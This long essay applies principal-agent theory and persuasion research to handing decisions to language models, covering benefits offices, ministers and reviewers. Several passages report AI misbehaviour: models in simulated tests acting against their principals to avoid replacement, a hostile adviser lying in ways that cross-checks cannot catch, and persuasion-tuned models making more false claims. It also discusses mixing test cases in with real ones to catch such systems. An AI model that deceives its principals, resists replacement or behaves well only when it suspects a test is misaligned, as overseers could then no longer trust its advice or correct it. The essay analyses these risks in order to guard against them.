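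Limits help the minister too. If she lets the official decide but forbids him to spend more than £1 billion, the expected loss with a 5 per cent chance of a zealot falls from 0.015 to about 0.011, and the limit hardly affects an ordinary official. Herrmann and colleagues raise a problem that a spending limit does not address. A capable AI system has options that a person lacks, such as sophisticated manipulation, and may get into situations that a person would never have faced. Delegating to it therefore changes which decisions come up as well as their quality.

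### Persuading a judge who makes no mistakes

The official in the flood example could say anything he liked. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow considered a persuader who must tell the truth but can choose what information to gather. Their example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and decides how to investigate, but must report whatever the investigation finds. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

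A perfect investigation would produce 30 convictions. Without one, the judge would convict no one, since a 30 per cent chance of guilt is too low. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and also 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works and can see that an implicated defendant is as likely to be guilty as not, so he convicts all 60.

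The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100. He would have been right just as often if he had acquitted everybody without hearing any evidence, so the prosecutor gets the whole benefit of the investigation.

The result depends on the prosecutor committing in advance to a method of investigating. Wolitzky treats this as the main difference from cheap talk, and thinks the assumption is often inappropriate. A prosecutor who could choose what to announce would say "guilty" every time, so the judge would learn nothing and acquit. Human advisers are seldom bound in this way, because they can slant each briefing as they write it. Software comes closer, since a developer's choices shape how a model selects and presents evidence in thousands of files at once. But the judge also knew that the investigation would implicate 30 innocent people, and a reviewer has no such figure for a language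 model unless somebody has measured it. She may therefore overestimate how reliable its findings are. A judge who made that mistake could be led to convict more than 60 of the 100 defendants, or all of them if she took every finding at face value.

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider an AI that may lie outright. A risky treatment works for 40 per cent of patients. The payoff is 1 for treating someone who needs it, −1 for treating someone who doesn't, and 0 for leaving a patient alone. A doctor who knows only the 40 per cent figure therefore treats nobody. She then gives the AI one more fact about each patient, which splits the patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, and asks it how that fact relates to the treatment.

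Suppose the smaller group consists of exactly the patients who would benefit. An AI that shares her aims tells her this, she treats only that group, and she gains 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI reports that two-thirds of the larger group would benefit and nobody in the smaller group would. Two-thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the lie fits everything she already knows. Comparing the AI's claims with established data would catch a clumsier lie, but it would not reveal that this report is false. She treats the whole larger group, none of whom would benefit, and loses 0.6 per patient.

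The proposed remedy is to restrict how many patients the AI can affect. Suppose only a quarter of patients need the treatment, and the AI learns a fact that only distinguishes 1 per cent of patients from the rest. It can then cause at most 1 per cent to be wrongly treated. To get the other 99 per cent treated, it would have to claim that at least half of them need it, and the doctor knows that the true figure is about a quarter. The protection is weaker where half the patients need treatment, because the AI can then lie about either group without contradicting what the doctor knows. Organisations have long protected themselves against people in a similar way, for instance by limiting what a new manager can sign for. Nobody has to understand the adviser's motives for this to work, but it also limits the good that an honest adviser can do.

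### Can anyone know a model's bias?

Ministers can usually guess an official's bias from the official's job. For example, an official who runs flood defences wants more of them, while one from the finance ministry wants fewer. A language model has no department to guess from, and its biases may differ from one subject to the next. Nobody could have guessed in this way that Claude Sonnet 4 would slightly favour minority religions in the experiment with loan applications.

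Human motives are sometimes hidden too. In the 1940s Kim Philby ran the section of British intelligence responsible for countering Soviet espionage while spying for the Soviet Union. Like the minister who is sure that she has an ordinary official, his employers assumed that a man of his background and position had the usual loyalties. Greater ability does not solve the problem either, in people or in software. *Advice and Competence* (2025), a theory of policy advice, finds that leaders often face a trade-off between an adviser's competence and the quality of the advice they can expect.

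Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that economists' principal-agent theory carries over to language models. They say a supervisor cannot see the material a model has read for its task, what its internal parameters are doing, or the reasoning behind the explanation it gives. The comparison with people holds up well on this point, because a supervisor cannot see what an official is thinking either.

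A model is easier to test than a human adviser. An office can use tests like the loan experiment to measure biases it thinks to look for, though the results may no longer hold once the supplier changes the model.

### An employee without a career

Human advisers also behave well because they have something to lose. When nobody can watch a subordinate, economists' usual solution is to tie his rewards to results. Rauba and colleagues illustrate this with a gold miner whose employer cannot see how hard he works. On a fixed wage, the miner doesn't work hard, and the employer expects to make $1,000. A $100 bonus for finding gold gives the miner a reason to work hard and raises the employer's expected profit to about $1,433.

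Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025), in *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models*, apply the same theory to companies that adopt these systems. Their example of an incentive again involves a person, a project manager who will deliver poor software on time unless his bonus depends on whether users like it. For choosing a language model, they recommend examining it beforehand, using benchmark tests, the developer's documentation and deliberate attacks. Economists call this screening, and an employer does the same by checking a candidate's degree. But the employer can still promote or dismiss the candidate after hiring him. No bonus gives a model a reason to be careful with a particular file, so companies have to rely almost entirely on checks before and during use.

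The threat of dismissal, which normally deters officials from misconduct, may not discipline an AI either. Rauba and colleagues cite simulated tests in which models from several developers acted against the people they were supposed to serve, partly because they had learned that they were about to be replaced.

Financial incentives do work on the company that supplies the model. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, explain why the usual price per token (a short piece of text) is a poor incentive. It rewards a supplier for long answers and needless deliberation, or for quietly substituting a cheaper model. They propose paying the supplier a share of the value of the result. Once that share passes a certain threshold, the supplier switches from the weaker model to the stronger one. Their experiments use mathematics and exam-style questions, which have right answers,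 but a benefits office may not learn that a page about a claimant's back was wrong unless the claimant appeals and a tribunal says so. Even a perfect contract would only give the supplier a reason to provide a good model, and would not make that model disclose a weak point in its own recommendation.

Careers are a far from perfect safeguard for human advisers. They reward officials for pleasing their superiors as well as for being right, and punishment can come very late. The finding against the official who misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt took nine years. Testing may be a substitute safeguard for machines. Fudenberg and Liang describe a proposal by Chen and colleagues to mix test cases in with real ones, so that a badly motivated system either reveals itself or behaves well all the time because any case could be a test. In theory this works completely if there are enough tests, the system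 has an imperfect memory, and it cannot tell which cases are tests.

### Rivals who can contradict

A minister who distrusts one department can ask another, and Wolitzky gives a simple argument for why this might work perfectly. The minister asks two officials who both know the right figure. She follows their advice if they agree and does something they would both hate if they disagree, so neither gains by lying while the other tells the truth. Wolitzky concedes that it is not always realistic to assume she has such a response. For example, a minister seems unlikely to cancel all flood defences because two departments' figures differ by £30 million.

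Adding an adviser can also make another adviser less truthful. Park and Squintani (2025) model a leader who can consult a loyal adviser, a biased expert who knows more, or both. As the expert's bias grows, the leader may have to leave out the loyal adviser to keep the expert truthful, and eventually has to replace the expert instead. If she is unsure how biased the expert is, a higher chance that he shares her aims can justify consulting both.

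An office can get a second opinion for pennies by giving the same file to another supplier's language model. But if both models learned from largely the same text, they may agree because they make the same mistakes. Rival human advisers can also share mistakes, and sometimes there is no rival to consult. In the first days of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy had nobody outside the Air Force who could contradict what it told him about bombing the missiles.

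A single adviser can still be useful if the minister asks for a comparison. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two products who wants to sell one of them but does not care which. Praise for either product alone would be worthless, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. The comparison raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds and leaves the buyer better off. An office could likewise ask a model which of two claims is stronger instead of whether to refuse each one. This only works if the model has no preference between the claimants, which the loan experiment gives some reason to doubt.

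### Unlimited time to argue

Eloquence has no effect in these models. The minister would learn as much if the flood official held up one of three coloured cards as she would from a forty-page memorandum, because she considers only what an adviser like him would say in each situation. This kind of theory therefore gives no reason to fear a language model because it writes well. Experiments would have to show whether good writing persuades people beyond the information it contains.

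Real readers are often less shrewd than the minister. *The Economics of Advice* (2011) considers financial advisers whose clients may or may not see through a sales pitch. Suppose the minister takes every figure literally. The official then names the budget he wants and gets it, so she has delegated the decision without meaning to. With a bias of £50 million she loses 0.0025, which is less than the shrewd minister loses by being suspicious, but with a bias of £500 million she loses 0.25. A reviewer who has always found her model reliable may therefore be right to defer to it, but have no protection if the model changes.

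The amount of argument also matters because it takes up the principal's attention. A human adviser gets perhaps an hour a week with the minister and has to choose what to fight for, so if he spends the hour on flood budgets, she learns that he thinks they matter. A language model can write an equally full case for every file, so she can't tell from how strongly it argues which files are important. Reading these cases also leaves her less time for her own enquiries, which lowers *E* in Aghion and Tirole's model.

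The same software could also raise *E*. The minister can ask where a figure came from, or what the briefing left out, at any hour and as often as she likes. Aghion and Tirole show that a human subordinate whose aims differ from his superior's may keep such information to himself, because a well-informed superior is more likely to overrule him. A model that answers freely could give a minister more real authority than she had over her officials. How much more depends on whether its answers describe what actually produced the recommendation. In the loan experiment, the stated reasons often did not.

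## How persuasive are language models compared with people?

Experiments test how language models affect readers who, unlike the economists' minister, can be swayed by good prose. In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each of them to talk with a language model that argues for the statement or, in the control group, with one that discusses something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again.

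In a made-up example, average agreement ends at 52 after the model's arguments and at 42 in the control group, so the model's effect is ten percentage points. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed much to begin with, and the control group accounts for people who would have changed their answers anyway. But an average effect of ten points could mean that everyone moved ten points or that one person in five moved fifty, and these could lead to very different numbers of people changing a yes-or-no decision.

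To compare models with people, researchers add a group who hear from a human persuader, ideally in the same format and for the same length of time. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), however, the human advocate for immigration appeared in a video lasting 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots could argue with participants for more than eight minutes. If the chatbots were more persuasive, the reason could be the extra time rather than greater skill.

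### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). In these, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Across all the versions tested, a conversation moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original change.

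Conversations were more persuasive than 200-word messages, by 41 per cent for GPT-4o and 52 per cent for GPT-4.5. The messages alone still moved people by about seven points. A page recommending that an office refuse a benefit claim is more like the message than the conversation, unless the reviewer starts asking the model questions.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained some models to persuade. A second model learned from about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. The persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies for each turn, and the software sent the one predicted to persuade most. This training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent and made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence also helped. Models given that instruction moved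 people by 10.6 points, 27 per cent more than models told only to be as persuasive as they could.

Personalisation added very little to the models' persuasive effect, though it is what many people fear most. Giving a model the participant's age, politics or stated reasons for an opinion raised the effect by about 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point.

A benefits office may get a more persuasive model even though it is unlikely to train one to win arguments. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's later training, whose details are not public. An office using GPT-4o could have received this change as an ordinary update.

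The office would also struggle to look up how persuasive its model is. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published automated tests on the same fifteen models, and the tests agreed only weakly about which models were most persuasive. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two of them and last on another. One reason is that capable models often refuse manipulative tasks, and a refusal scores the same as a failed attempt. A low score may therefore reflect refusals rather than how convincing the model's honest recommendations are.

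### More claims and more false ones

The most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce the least accurate claims. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The update that made GPT-4o more persuasive also reduced its accuracy by about 13 percentage points.

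The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making many claims. A model explicitly told to invent information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The total number of checkable claims predicted persuasion, and a model that produces many claims quickly seems to get more of them wrong.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points. It made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30 per cent of them were inaccurate. A reviewer who received 22 claims and had fifteen minutes for each file would have about 40 seconds to check each claim, with no time left to consider what they implied together.

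### Competing with human persuaders

The first studies comparing models with people did not show that either was more persuasive overall. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined twelve comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The models' average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Results differed between studies by much more than chance would explain.

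Their search ended in May 2025, and several of the comparisons used GPT-3, an old model by current standards. Seven of the twelve also used a single written message, a format in which models may have little advantage. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) gave 835 Americans texts on divisive issues and found that GPT-4's arguments, although tailored to each reader, changed opinions no more than neutral text did.

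Live conversation produced a different result. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz while a persuader argued for either the right answer or a wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers gave the right answer 89 per cent of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it and 85 per cent when a person did. They gave the wrong answer 46 per cent of the time when Claude argued for it and 35 per cent when a person did, so Claude's lead was larger when it was misleading people. Unlike the human persuaders' influence, Claude's weakened as the quiz went on, apparently because quiz takers found out that the AI was unreliable.

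These persuaders had a financial motive but no special talent. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much stronger opponents, including four world debating champions and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. Both groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a model.

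| Persuader | Average change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then used more facts, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. No individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

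This experiment also measured how many people changed sides. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of people. If officials responded as these participants did, an adviser with this advantage would change many more yes-or-no decisions than a human adviser would.

### At human speed, the advantage disappeared

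The debaters took about a minute and a half to write each reply, which averaged 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The estimated difference in persuasiveness between this version and the coached debaters was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

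A model's advantage over a human persuader is a difference of degree, judging by what happens when speed and volume are held constant. An office could remove much of that advantage by limiting the length of the model's replies, although the reviewer might then miss facts she needed. The slower AI is still something new compared with a form or a coded rule, because it argued as well as a world-class debater and they cannot argue at all.

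The experiment also gave people less time than many advisers have. They could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. The flood official in the ministry has a week to write his briefing, which is easily enough time to include 37 claims. So the result is better evidence about a minister who questions a model in real time than about one who reads a prepared paper. None of these experiments compared a current model with an expert who had a week to write.

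Participants were also poor at recognising falsehoods, whether they came from a person or an AI. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. A human adviser who imitated the AI's style could exploit the same weakness, but would probably need a team of researchers to keep up with the AI.

### When people know it is a machine

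An official usually knows when a recommendation came from software. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that isolate the effect of knowing this. A language model argued against whatever position participants first took on questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking to an AI, and others believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

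This seems to be because people think an AI's position is fixed and see little point in trying to change it. That assumption is probably wrong for at least some current models. In Suttle and Lillis's tests, for example, a Claude judge often reversed its own rulings when challenged. A reviewer who keeps her objection to herself may therefore skip a check that would have worked.

A language model wrote the arguments in both cases in Tomaino's experiments, so neither speed nor volume explains the difference. This is some evidence that a human adviser and a machine differ in kind, and it provides the comparison missing from the nuclear-crisis thesis. But people chatting about exercise, unlike a reviewer, have no duty to object. Showing a reviewer a few cases in which an objection changed the model's answer might be enough to correct the mistake.

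Warning people that a chatbot has been instructed to persuade them is less promising. In a shopping experiment, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026) instructed a chatbot to steer customers towards sponsored products, and about 61 per cent chose one. When the researchers labelled those products as sponsored and told customers in advance that the chatbot would promote some items, 56 per cent still chose one, a drop small enough to be due to chance. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its purpose, only 41 per cent did.

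People may be more wary of political motives than of commercial ones. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that models persuade less when people think the models are politically biased. Customers who saw the sponsored label also knew about a bias, but most apparently did not allow for it.

### Persuasion without instructions

In most of these experiments, somebody told the model to persuade, whereas a benefits office would normally tell it to assess a claim. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasive techniques in conversations where nobody had asked for any. They simulated people seeking information or advice from five models on subjects including politics, marketing and mental health. They found at least one technique in 7,654 of the 7,657 replies they analysed, compared with 63 per cent of popular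 human answers to similar questions on Reddit.

The study defined persuasion techniques broadly. The most common was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 69 per cent of the models' replies and 23 per cent of the human ones. By this standard, almost any recommendation that gives reasons counts as persuasive, and an office would be worse off if the model stopped giving reasons. The researchers also used simulated people, so they could not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. The most worrying result for a delegate is probably that about a third of the replies used framing, which means presenting a matter so that some features stand out more than others.

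Chatbots can change people's opinions without being asked to persuade them. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots' summaries of historical events, written in response to simple questions, influenced readers' social and political views. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this happened even when the summaries were accurate. Unlike the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory, someone who asks a chatbot about history doesn't know how it chose what to include.

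### Do the effects survive outside the experiment?

Several writers doubt that these results carry over well to ordinary life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that campaigns and intelligence agencies already have the technology, yet there is no evidence that it works on the public as it does in studies. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks the advantage probably does not hold outside the lab. The effects can be modest even in experiments. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

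The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in their contest with experts five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A much smaller experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), found no fading after two weeks, but only about 45 people took part in the follow-up.

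The fading of persuasion is a serious obstacle for a political campaign, because voters have months to change their minds again. It is less reassuring in an office, where a reviewer who finds a recommendation convincing for ten minutes can sign a refusal in that time. The refusal stays in force after she loses confidence in the recommendation.

The objection that researchers paid people to listen is also weaker in an office. Most voters would not spend fifteen minutes discussing immigration with a chatbot, but a reviewer is paid to read what the model has written. In this respect, the experiments resemble a reviewer's job more than an election.

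Changing people's opinions and getting them to act appear to be separate skills, which makes these results harder to apply to decisions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Concentrating on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign, although it still raised signing by 16 points.

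Opinions changed most among people who did not already support the petition, while the effect on signing was mainly among those who did. If the same is true of officials, a model may have the most influence over a minister who already leans towards an option but has been putting off the decision.

The contest with experts also tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Donating part of £1 is a real but easy decision. When researchers offered participants another bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

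### Ministers, judges and commanders

None of these experiments tested a minister, a judge or a military commander making an official decision. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) came closer than most in subject matter. In it, 336 members of the public talked to a chatbot and then decided whether to change American defence spending. Those whose chatbot framed the issue around particular values chose different budgets from those whose chatbot was neutral. A defence minister would have to defend the budget to colleagues and parliament, which might make her harder to persuade, or more willing to adopt an argument the chatbot supplied.

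Knowing more about the subject offers modest protection. In the contest with human persuaders, the AI's lead was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew relatively more. But both groups were ordinary members of the public, and an official who has worked on floods for fifteen years knows far more than either. A minister eight months into the job may be closer in knowledge to the participants than to her own staff.

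A judge normally hears an answer to every argument, but participants in these experiments heard from one persuader at a time. If both sides in a case used equally good models, their advantages might largely cancel out. The risk that the judge would miss false claims, as the participants did, would then be a greater worry than the models' eloquence, because the judge would have twice as many claims to check.

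A commander facing a missile warning may have too little time to be persuaded in this way. The conversations in the contest typically lasted 14 minutes, and the AI's advantage came from the number of claims it could fit into them. A president with six minutes could read only a few paragraphs, and a warning centre has few facts to put in them. But a model could fill those paragraphs with general claims about how the enemy fights, and nobody would have time to check them.

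## Do reviewers still catch errors when the machine gives good-sounding reasons?

The main danger of a persuasive language model in a benefits office is that it will persuade reviewers to sign refusals they should have stopped. Researchers study this by planting errors in a machine's advice and counting how often people follow them. People were already following bad advice in experiments done long before machines could give reasons.

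### Deference to machines that gave no reasons

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and distinguishes two kinds of error. Operators make errors of omission when they miss a problem because no alarm sounded, and errors of commission when they act on a wrong recommendation. Beginners, experts and teams all made both kinds, and the review concluded that training and instructions do not prevent them.

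The review also covered complacency, in which people stop watching a machine closely. This happens when other tasks compete for their attention, so a reviewer with fewer files should be less prone to it.

AI suggestions can mislead specialists even without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious they look. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

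People also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's correct answer. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Following advice and judging it

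Managers can test a reviewer by slipping ten known errors into a batch of files and counting how many she catches. They also need to measure how often she follows correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected every file would catch all ten errors. If she begins to follow correct and incorrect recommendations more often, by the same amount, she has become more trusting. If the gap between the two rates shrinks, she has become worse at telling good advice from bad.

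Suppose a language model recommends approving or rejecting each of 100 claims and gets 10 of them wrong. A reviewer follows 80 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 90 per cent of the right ones. She catches two errors but overturns nine correct recommendations. The office ends up with 83 correct decisions, compared with 90 if it had accepted every recommendation.

More generally, let *p* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that she rejects, and *r* the share of right ones that she rejects. Review improves the result only if

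*pc* > (1 − *p*)*r*.

In the example, the reviewer corrects 2 claims in every 100 but overturns 9 that the model had right. With the same habits, she would improve on the model only if it were wrong more than a third of the time. She becomes less useful as the model improves, because it leaves her fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to overturn. If the model erred on two claims in 100 and she didn't change, the office would get about 89 right with her review, compared with 98 without it.

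This assumes that rejecting a recommendation means deciding the opposite. If the reviewer instead passes the 11 files she doubts to a colleague, who investigates all 11 and gets them right, the office makes 92 correct decisions, two more than the model alone. Some errors may also matter more than others. Stopping two wrongful refusals could justify nine mistaken awards if the refusals would have left two sick people with no income.

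### Do explanations help?

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of adding reasons to an AI's answer. The 320 participants predicted either whether a secondary-school student would pass a course or whether someone in old American census data earned more than a certain amount. For each case, they saw a short table of facts, such as the student's study hours and absences, and GPT-4o's prediction. A quarter of the participants received no explanation. The others also saw an explanation that the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

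The explanations were about equally long, and the researchers used only cases in which the model made the same prediction in all three styles. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right. The model was right in roughly two-thirds of the student cases and three-quarters of the census cases.

The participants' accuracy hardly differed between the four groups, although Marusich and her co-authors had expected it to fall as the explanations became more persuasive. People followed the model more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. Mildly persuasive explanations seemed to have a similar effect, though that difference could be chance. The effect tapered off with extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

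People's results did not improve, even though they were following a model that is usually right. A further analysis suggests why. People who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations made people more likely to follow the prediction, and the increase was at least as large when it was wrong as when it was right. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

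Every group handled the same number of cases, so volume cannot explain the extra trust in wrong predictions. With speed and volume held constant, a model that gives reasons may therefore differ in kind from a program that gives only an answer. Telling the model to write plainly would not protect reviewers, since the neutral explanations raised reliance the most. But a paragraph from a human colleague might have had the same effect, which the experiment did not test.

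Radiologists were more accurate when GPT-4 gave step-by-step reasoning with its diagnosis. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group with step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than the group given little or no explanation.

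GPT-4's reasoning did not seem to make its wrong answers more convincing. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30 per cent of the time, and those who saw only the diagnosis did so 25 to 31 per cent of the time. Those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses agreed with the first one 63 to 80 per cent of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. The minister choosing between three flood-defence options is in a similar position.

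Each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists, and GPT-4 itself was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The benefit remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy, but it was not significant in the cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format.

The two experiments differ in many ways, but it probably matters a lot that only the radiologists could check the reasoning. A radiologist can compare each step with the scan, while someone guessing whether a stranger will pass a course has no way to check whether two absences are a bad sign. A benefits reviewer who has only the model's summary of the doctor's letter is more like the guesser, but having the letter itself would put her closer to the radiologist.

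Explanations may also have no effect. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found that they did not significantly increase how closely people followed an AI's suggestion. Several participants had evidently read the explanation, because they objected that the factors in it made no physiological sense.

### Right and wrong answers to the same puzzles

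*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Across three experiments with 1,372 participants, people could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. On about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, hidden instructions made the chatbot give the tempting wrong answer with a short, confident justification.

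In the first experiment, people without a chatbot solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those with access to one solved 71 per cent when it was set to give right answers and 32 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it about half the time. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than people working alone, even though around half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

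The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest unlimited time. Those who consulted the chatbot followed 72 per cent of its wrong answers with the time limit and 75 per cent without the limit. Extra time did not make participants noticeably more likely to reject a wrong answer, though it helped those who rejected one to find the right answer. This suggests that longer deadlines alone may not be enough for reviewers in a benefits office to catch the machine's errors.

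Money and feedback helped more. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right advice, so they had become better at judging it, not just more suspicious.

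The table applies these rates to the office with 100 claims, again assuming that rejecting a recommendation reverses the decision.

| Reviewer | Follows right answers | Follows wrong answers | Correct decisions if the model gets 90 right | Review helps if the model's error rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 80% | 83 | 33% |
| Shaw and Nave, no bonus or feedback | 88% | 80% | 81 | 38% |
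| Shaw and Nave, bonus and feedback | 92% | 58% | 87 | 16% |

Even with the motivated reviewer, this office would do slightly worse than with the model alone. The office would also struggle to give her the same feedback, because it may not learn for months whether a refusal was wrong. The experiment combined the bonus with the feedback, so its results don't show which one helped.

These results are harder to apply because the chatbot was wrong about half the time, far more often than any system an office would keep. The experiment therefore overstates the damage a good model would do, but it also makes review look more useful than it would be in an office. If half the recommendations were wrong, participants who had no bonus or feedback would raise the number of correct decisions out of 100 from 50 to about 54. If a tenth were wrong, they would lower it from 90 to 81.

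People may also check a reliable machine less. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer whose model is right 98% of the time has little practice at rejecting its answers, like the officers who rarely saw a computer-generated false alarm.

### Giving up "I don't know"

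The office with 100 claims did best when the reviewer referred doubtful files to a colleague, but to do that she has to notice that she doesn't know the answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured how AI affects this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about tiny visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and participants could always decline to answer. Some participants could also get advice from a language model that the researchers had chosen because it almost always answered these questions wrongly.

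In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44 per cent of the questions, while people who could consult the model declined 3 per cent. The effect was much the same when the advice appeared automatically. In the experiments where nothing was at stake, people answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2 per cent with it, so the model's advice must have replaced some correct answers that people would otherwise have given. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

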